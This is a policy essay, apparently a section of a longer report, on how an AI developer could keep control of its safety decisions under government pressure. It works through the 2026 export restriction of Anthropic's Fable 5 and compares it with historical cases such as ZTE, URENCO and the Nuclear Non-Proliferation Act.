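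| Rule | Named test | Outside monitor | Lasting penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX grounding | Specific changes to software and training | Several national regulators | Each could ground the aircraft again | Safer aircraft, late return in China |
| India's supplier liability | None | The nuclear regulator | Removed for most defects | Weaker |
| ZTE's export compliance | Audits of its compliance | Officers answering to Commerce | Suspended ban for ten years | Stronger than the 2017 settlement, weaker than the ban |
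| Fable 5's safeguards | One technique blocked, no published pass mark | CAISI, with unpublished findings | Commerce can restore the controls | Narrow gain, at a price |
| EU rules for high-risk AI | Standards unfinished | National authorities | Fines | Delay proposed |
| US–China military AI | None | None | None | A spoken promise |

Safety rules are harder for politicians to trade away when compliance can be tested. Trump could tell Commerce to save ZTE, but no president could have convinced European engineers that MCAS read two sensors when it read one. The AI Act shows the opposite problem, because its unfinished standards give anyone who wants a delay a respectable reason for one. Fable 5's test covered only the technique that had caused the dispute, so passing it proved little about resistance to other jailbreaks.

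A monitor is most useful when it doesn't answer to the people who made the bargain. The European aviation regulator could say no to Boeing without asking Washington. CAISI belongs to the department that imposed and lifted the controls on Anthropic and that also negotiates over chips. CAISI's engineers may be honest, but a foreign government that wants to know whether Fable 5 returned because it was safe has only the word of the department and the company.

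The penalty has to be predictable as well as lasting. ZTE knew what would bring back the ban, but Commerce can restore the controls on Anthropic if "circumstances" change, which might mean a new jailbreak or a dispute. Because that condition is so vague, the threat keeps the company attentive to officials but only sometimes to safety.

There are only a few cases here, and the conditions may be signs of a strong rule more than causes of one. Aviation regulators had decades of practice and had to explain two crashes, and officials who care about a rule are also more likely to insist on a monitor. Even a good penalty works only if someone is willing to use it. In 2022 a federal judge in Texas found that ZTE had violated the probation from its 2017 guilty plea, but let the probation end on schedule without further punishment.

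## What would let a company keep control of its safety decisions?

When Boeing repaired the 737 MAX, European engineers could check the work and keep the aircraft grounded if the repairs failed their review. An AI company that disagrees with its own government has no such independent regulator to back it up. It has to rely on its own strengths unless governments agree to limit what they can do to it.

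### Being hard to replace

In April 2026 the Pentagon was still excluding Anthropic as a supply-chain risk while other parts of the government were trying to get its newest model, Mythos Preview. The Energy and Treasury departments help protect the electric grid and the banks, and could use the model to find weaknesses in those systems. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reports that White House officials were discussing terms with the company. "There's progress with the White House," one official said, but none with the Pentagon.

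Amodei then met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Axios, both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute out of the meeting. The White House afterwards called the meeting "productive and constructive". A defence official had earlier said "these guys are that good" to explain why the Pentagon kept negotiating for so long.

Officials listened to Anthropic because its product was good, and the company didn't have to give up its two limits on military use, which hardly affected a department worried about the grid. The product's quality also helped in court. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in August that officials were still discussing work with Mythos "in an array of sensitive contexts", which she found inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

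But the Pentagon's ban stayed in place, and the abilities that made officials want Mythos also gave them a reason to control it. About two months after the meeting, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's next models off the market. A technical lead also fades. By the end of the year, OpenAI had models that could break into well-defended networks too.

### Going to court

Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon produced conflicting rulings. Its customers can also sue the government, as Legion, an American company that makes software for litigators, did over the June cut-off. Legion told a federal court that losing Fable 5 had caused it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the directive went beyond what export law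 allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026).

A customer that sues officials can be blunter than the company because the customer does not need a licence from them. In a statement that week, Anthropic said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter.

A court may dismiss the case now that the controls are gone. Legion could respond with a doctrine that Judge Lin applied to the Pentagon, under which a defendant cannot avoid a ruling by stopping its conduct unless it is clear that the conduct will not recur. Commerce has said it may reimpose the controls, which strengthens Legion's argument.

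Suits like this protect a company's freedom to release a model, but not to withhold one. Legion wanted Fable 5 whether or not the jailbreak was dangerous. If Anthropic withheld a model that Washington had promised to a foreign ministry, Anthropic's customers would have little reason to defend the decision, and some might sue to get the model.

Courts are also slow. Just Security had expected judges to stop a permit system that had no basis in statute, but Commerce relied on an existing statute, and the models were available again before any judge had ruled.

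Outsiders can also sue for information. In September, the advocacy group Protect Democracy went to court to enforce its request for records about the unpublished review framework (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). If it wins, a company that disagrees with a decision could at least show where officials had departed from their own rules.

### Operating under several governments

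A company with business in many countries can hope that one government will protect it from another. Microsoft has promised European customers that it will go to court if any government orders it to suspend cloud services in Europe. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by Louise Marie Hurel of the British defence institute RUSI, cites this pledge as a sign that some companies have learned to anticipate Washington's moves. The pledge may reassure customers, but the June letter took effect within hours, long before a lawsuit could have helped them.

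Since 1996 the EU has had a stronger measure, a "blocking statute" that forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions. When the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU extended the statute to cover them. The French oil company Total left Iran anyway, because it could not risk losing access to American banks. The French government could not protect that access, whereas it had authority over Dresser France's compressors because they were in France.

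American AI developers are closer to Total's position. Anthropic could open a laboratory in London, but the Commerce Department would still have jurisdiction over its headquarters and models.

### Lobbying and the Ericsson case

Lobbying works best before a government has announced its decision. Developers bargained over the government's review period before the president signed the June order, and the final period was much shorter. But the industry had little influence over what happened next. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) describes companies that had relied heavily on the president being hands-off and were struggling to respond by the end of June, including some that wanted Biden-style regulation back.

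A company may use its influence over its government to protect sales. In October 2020 Sweden's telecoms regulator barred the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE from the country's new 5G networks, after advice from the armed forces and the security service. The Swedish equipment maker Ericsson no longer faced its strongest rival in its home market, but its chief executive, Börje Ekholm, criticised the ban as a restriction on free competition. The newspaper Dagens Nyheter reported that Ekholm also lobbied the trade minister by text message and hinted that the company might leave Sweden.

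Ericsson had a large business in China, and Chinese officials had warned that Swedish companies could suffer. Beijing was using access to its market as leverage, and Ericsson's lobbying passed that pressure on to the Swedish government, though Ekholm may sincerely have believed in open markets. Sweden kept the ban, and its courts upheld it. In the summer of 2021, the state-owned operator China Mobile gave Ericsson about 2% of a 5G contract, compared with about 11% the year before.

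If Ekholm had succeeded, a company acting independently of its home government would have weakened a security rule. An AI developer with a large foreign customer could be tempted to do the same, and might describe its commercial interest as a safety concern. Any protection for a company's safety decisions therefore has to distinguish them from its other decisions.

### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon explained why a company's leverage over a government tends to shrink, a pattern he called the obsolescing bargain. Before a foreign company digs a mine, the host country needs its money and skill, and the company can go elsewhere, so it gets generous terms. Once the mine is working, the company cannot move it, and there is no longer a risk of finding no ore. The host can then raise taxes or take the mine over.

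The American copper company Kennecott tried to delay the process in Chile in the 1960s. When it sold the state a majority of its El Teniente mine, it committed future output to customers in Europe and Asia and sold foreign banks the right to collect those customers' payments. The political scientist Theodore Moran interpreted this as a way to ensure that a seizure would harm people in several countries. Chile nationalised the mine in 1971 anyway, but it agreed to keep paying a debt to Kennecott after the company got Chilean assets in New York frozen.

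Vernon's theory fits data centres only partly. The building and its power supply cannot move, but the chips fall behind newer ones within a few years, so the host still needs the next shipment. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 is building the campus, so much of the sunk investment is also the host's. In a 1987 study of American manufacturers in developing countries, Stephen Kobrin found that bargains in that industry generally did not shift in the host's favour over time, because hosts kept needing technology that the parent companies controlled. By that reasoning, OpenAI would keep some leverage over the Emirates as long as it makes better models than any other company willing to supply the country.

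Unlike a mine, a model can stay on the company's own servers even after expensive training. The company loses leverage as competitors catch up, but it can regain it with each new generation of models. If it installs a model's weights on a customer's hardware, it immediately loses its leverage over that version.

Vernon's theory was about host governments, but it describes an AI company's home government better. A start-up can choose where to settle, but a developer with thousands of employees and huge computing contracts in the United States cannot realistically leave, and Washington has been able to change the terms. A company should therefore negotiate its safety conditions while it can still walk away, before it signs a contract or breaks ground.

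### A law with published criteria

When Commerce restricted Fable 5, developers did not know what standard the model had failed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval. In SC Magazine UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*, the lawyer Fiona Phillips points out that under established export controls, governments usually announce restrictions in advance so that businesses can plan around them.

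In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner proposes that Congress set clear requirements for frontier models and perhaps give the president a temporary power to restrict one. Any restriction would come with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court, and Congress might be able to override it. These protections would apply whichever legal power the president used, so officials could not avoid them by sending another export letter.

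Conner accepts that the June restriction may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but worries that secret rules would allow abuse. A president could, for example, give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back one company's release while letting a competitor's go ahead.

Part of the necessary system already exists. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the June executive order laid the foundation for mandatory review by creating a government benchmark for dangerous abilities, though the order disclaimed any intention to require such review. The EU has gone further. Its AI Act publishes the conditions under which the AI Office can demand information and evaluate a model, as Hurel notes, and it also lets the European Commission tell a provider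 to restrict or withdraw a model.

Free-speech law offers a way to speed up the review. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court allowed a state to screen films before release only if the censor acted quickly, went to court to justify a ban and carried the burden of proof. It is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that a licensing regime should include First Amendment protections regardless. Under the *Freedman* rule, Commerce would have had to persuade a judge within days that Fable 5 was dangerous, instead of waiting for someone to sue.

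The weakest point is that judges may be unable or unwilling to check the government's evidence. The criteria could be public while the test results stayed classified, and judges usually defer to officials on national security. Congress could not easily step in either. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), it can overturn an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. A statute about blocking releases would also not protect a company when the government wants it to supply a model. Congress would need to add that no licence or contract may depend on removing a safeguard for reasons unrelated to safety.

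### Access guarantees between governments

After the June cut-off, researchers Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski looked for ways to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from losing a model overnight. They recommend that Britain negotiate access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts, according to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026). They also want Britain to run frontier models locally, out of reach of a "foreign kill switch", and to record the risk of losing access in its national risk registers.

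They do not think open-weight models solve the problem. The US government has reportedly considered restricting Chinese open models domestically. If it asked allies to do the same, Britain would depend on the US government for both its main supply of models and its fallback.

A guarantee would make access less useful as a bargaining asset, because Washington would have promised not to withdraw it for unrelated reasons. Officials would then have less reason to press the company during a trade dispute. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the supplier would benefit too. Europe funded its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, and China built BeiDou because America could deny them the GPS signal.

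The promise is only as reliable as the government that makes it. The US, for example, suspended its technology deal with Britain. A treaty would be harder to abandon, but it would need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate.

If the US government guarantees Britain a model and Anthropic then finds a serious flaw in it, the guarantee could become a reason to keep the model running. Installing the model locally makes this worse, because the company cannot withdraw the weights or force anyone to install a repair. A good agreement would let the developer suspend a model on published safety grounds in every country at once, including its own, so that neither government could use the safety exception to cut off only the other.

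### Test results that allies recognise

Hurel wants governments and companies to agree on shared standards for access. In Hurel's view, "trusted partner" is a political label used in place of a technical one, and nobody has explained whether a review needs 30 days or whether that was simply the period the parties could agree on. Hurel proposes rules that work across borders, with some details published quickly, including what triggers a review and what a partner must do to qualify, and formal standards left for later.

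A common standard could help a company keep its independence, because without one each developer negotiates with its government alone. Governments could still apply pressure, but a company could answer that it had met the same test as everyone else.

Allied institutes could go further and recognise one another's results. Governments already do this for security tests of ordinary computer products under an arrangement called the Common Criteria. Five countries, including the United States and Britain, began it in 1998, and others have joined since. An approved laboratory in one country tests a product, such as a firewall, and the other members accept the certificate without repeating the tests.

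Several institutes would apply the same published test to a frontier model. If Washington blocked a model that the British and Japanese institutes had passed, it would have to explain the difference. If Washington pressed a company to release a model that those institutes had failed, the company could cite their findings.

Recognition under Common Criteria also has limits. It generally covers only the less demanding levels of testing, and a member can decline a certificate on national security grounds. Governments are likely to be just as cautious about models that can attack computer networks. Hurel concedes that standards change more slowly than security policy. The larger weakness is that an institute that cannot get a model has no result to share. In September 2026, a request from the White House was enough to put the British institute's early access in doubt.

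### Contracts that fix permitted uses

A company can write its limits into the contract before it supplies a model. Anthropic did this with the Pentagon, and Amodei later said the company had never tried to limit the military's use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". When both sides accept a limit in advance, it is easier to tell a safety refusal from a commercial one, because the company cannot invent a limit later when a better offer arrives.

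The same approach would suit a data centre abroad. The agreement could list the uses the developer will not support, the tests a model must pass before it runs there, and who decides when the parties disagree about a test result.

In September 2026 the appeals court in Washington made such terms riskier for companies that sell to the American government. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by Burke Kappler for a technology trade association, explains that the majority read "manipulate" in the 2018 procurement act as skilfully arranging, operating or controlling a product, and "deny" as declining to allow something. The association's members have an interest in setting their own terms, but under those definitions an enforceable limit on use does look like evidence against the supplier.

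Congress could fix this by amending the act to require deception or hostile intent, which is how the dissenting judge read it. No amendment would help a company find out whether the government had broken a contract, however. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it would probably have learned of a breach from a journalist or a whistleblower, if at all.

### Keeping trade negotiators out of safety decisions

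The Commerce Department tests models, restricts their export and takes part in trade talks. The simplest way to stop officials from trading away a safety decision is to give that decision to someone else. Congress did this for nuclear exports in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. The independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether an export of reactor fuel meets legal criteria. The president can overrule a refusal but has to do so openly, and Congress then has a limited time to object.

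India soon tested the system. The United States had agreed in 1963 to supply fuel for a power station at Tarapur, near Bombay. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and refused the international inspection of all its nuclear sites that the new law required. In May 1980 the commission voted unanimously against further shipments. President Carter overruled it in June, partly because Washington wanted good relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 to stop the sale, but the Senate allowed it, 48 to 46.

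Diplomacy decided the outcome, and the public could see that it had. The commission's judgement stayed on the record, the president took responsibility for overriding it, and two votes in the Senate could have changed the result. In June 2026, by contrast, the public never saw the evaluation behind the Fable 5 letter. A similar commission for AI would make it harder for officials to present a diplomatic decision as a technical one, whether they chose to hold back a model or allow its release.

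The commission's independence is the weakest point. President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit important regulations to the White House for review, and later, in June 2025, dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A commission gives a company little protection if the president can fire its members for votes he dislikes.

### URENCO

All these proposals leave one home government in charge. URENCO, which enriches uranium for power stations, has answered to three governments since it was founded. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo, which governs the company, in March 1970.

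The company's technology, like an AI model that can both repair and attack software, has both beneficial and dangerous uses. Its centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that reactors need, but the same machines can keep concentrating it until the uranium is pure enough for a bomb. Each of the three countries had been developing centrifuges and wanted a European alternative to American fuel, but none was willing to let another sell the technology as it pleased.

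The treaty created a Joint Committee with representatives of the three governments. It decides unanimously on the questions that matter most for proliferation:

- the conditions for exporting enriched uranium and centrifuge technology
- safeguards against military use
- which information is secret
- changes in the company's ownership

URENCO's managers have no vote on these matters. They run the plants, find customers and set prices, and the committee stays out of daily business.

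The company cannot make uranium for weapons or share its technology without permission, and it needs the governments' approval for its customers. Its owners cannot freely sell their shares. In return, the company got stable rules, and no single partner can use the company's exports as a private bargaining asset.

The arrangement was tested after West Germany agreed in 1975 to sell Brazil a set of nuclear reactors, which URENCO was to supply with fuel. Brazil had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Dutch parliament objected. The Dutch government held out for stricter controls on the plutonium the reactors would produce, while its partners pressed it to agree. It consented in 1978, after Brazil accepted conditions on storing plutonium. By then West Germany was planning its own enrichment plant at Gronau, so the Dutch risked losing work as well as influence.

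The Dutch veto added a safeguard to the German deal and forced a public argument about an export that West Germany had already promised, but it did not stop the deal. It also did nothing to prevent theft, and during the same years Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer working for a Dutch subcontractor, copied centrifuge designs that Pakistan later used in its weapons programme.

#### Why equal partners matter

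Each URENCO partner contributed money and technology, and Britain and the Netherlands had their own plants from the start. Each veto was credible because a government that ignored the others risked breaking up the company and losing their contributions.

Suppose the United States, Britain and Japan signed a similar treaty for Anthropic. The United States would still have the headquarters, most of the researchers and legal power over the company. If the British and Japanese members vetoed a deal, the United States could leave the treaty and keep the product. Britain and Japan would then lose their votes and perhaps their access to the product.

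Allies would need to bring something that Washington could not easily replace. The best candidate is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. A treaty that covered both the machines and the models would let the Dutch government make a real threat, though it would also turn ASML into more of a bargaining asset than it already is. Money and data centres would help less because America has plenty of both.

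Two other differences make URENCO hard to copy. Its governments helped to set it up, whereas Anthropic's private investors would expect a lot in return for giving up control. Unanimous decisions are also slow, and AI models become outdated faster than centrifuges. The partners could argue about Brazil for years because a centrifuge stays useful for decades, but a model may be out of date before a committee reaches a decision.

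URENCO also did not keep control of its safety decisions, because the treaty gave the most important ones to governments. But those decisions did not depend on one government's diplomacy. Avoiding that dependence may be a more realistic aim for an AI developer that cannot expect full independence.

### Would this only give more power to executives?

A rule that protects a company's decisions will also protect some bad ones. Nobody elected Dario Amodei or Börje Ekholm, and the dispute with the Pentagon has already raised the question of whether a private company should be able to veto a government's plans.

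The objection is strongest when a company wants to release a model its government thinks is dangerous. Under all of the proposals, the government would have to explain itself but could still block the release. The proposals would instead protect a company that wants to hold a model back. If the access guarantees include an exception for safety, either the company or the government could stop a release, and neither could easily force one.

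Such caution has drawbacks, because network defenders couldn't use Mythos 5 while it was offline. A company that withholds a model should therefore have to publish its reasons and review them after a fixed period.

The Ericsson case suggests a second condition. The protection should cover only reasons the company published in its safety framework before the dispute began, and claims that outside testers can check. Executives also write the framework, so they should have to announce changes well in advance. A refusal to sell to a competitor's customers, or a prediction about another country's foreign policy, would get no protection.

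If the government still thinks the refusal is wrong, it can look for another supplier or ask the legislature to compel the company. A law passed after open debate has much more democratic legitimacy than a promise made at a summit, which voters may never hear about.

### Would a government under pressure override the rules anyway?

Governments are sometimes willing to override a regulator or a treaty. Carter overruled the nuclear commission, and the British prosecutor who dropped the BAE inquiry testified that he would have dropped it even if the anti-bribery convention forbade it.

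But even a breakable rule can change a company's decision. In the simple model of refusal, the company put the expected harm from complying at 50, and it complied once it expected to lose 70 by refusing. Suppose a new law requires a hearing before any penalty takes effect, and this cuts the damage a punishment would do from 200 to 100. If the chance of punishment is still 0.25, the company now expects to lose 20 in profit and 25 in damage by refusing. The total of 45 is less than the harm, so the company holds the model back, even though the government can still punish it.

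Delay also helps because diplomatic deadlines are short. A minister who wants a model released before Friday's summit gains little from a power that takes a month to use. The same delay would be dangerous if a model were helping attackers break into hospitals, so any such law would need an emergency exception. Officials would be tempted to declare an emergency whenever a negotiation was going badly. The exception should therefore expire within days unless a judge renews it, and the officials who invoke it should have to publish their reasons once the danger has passed.
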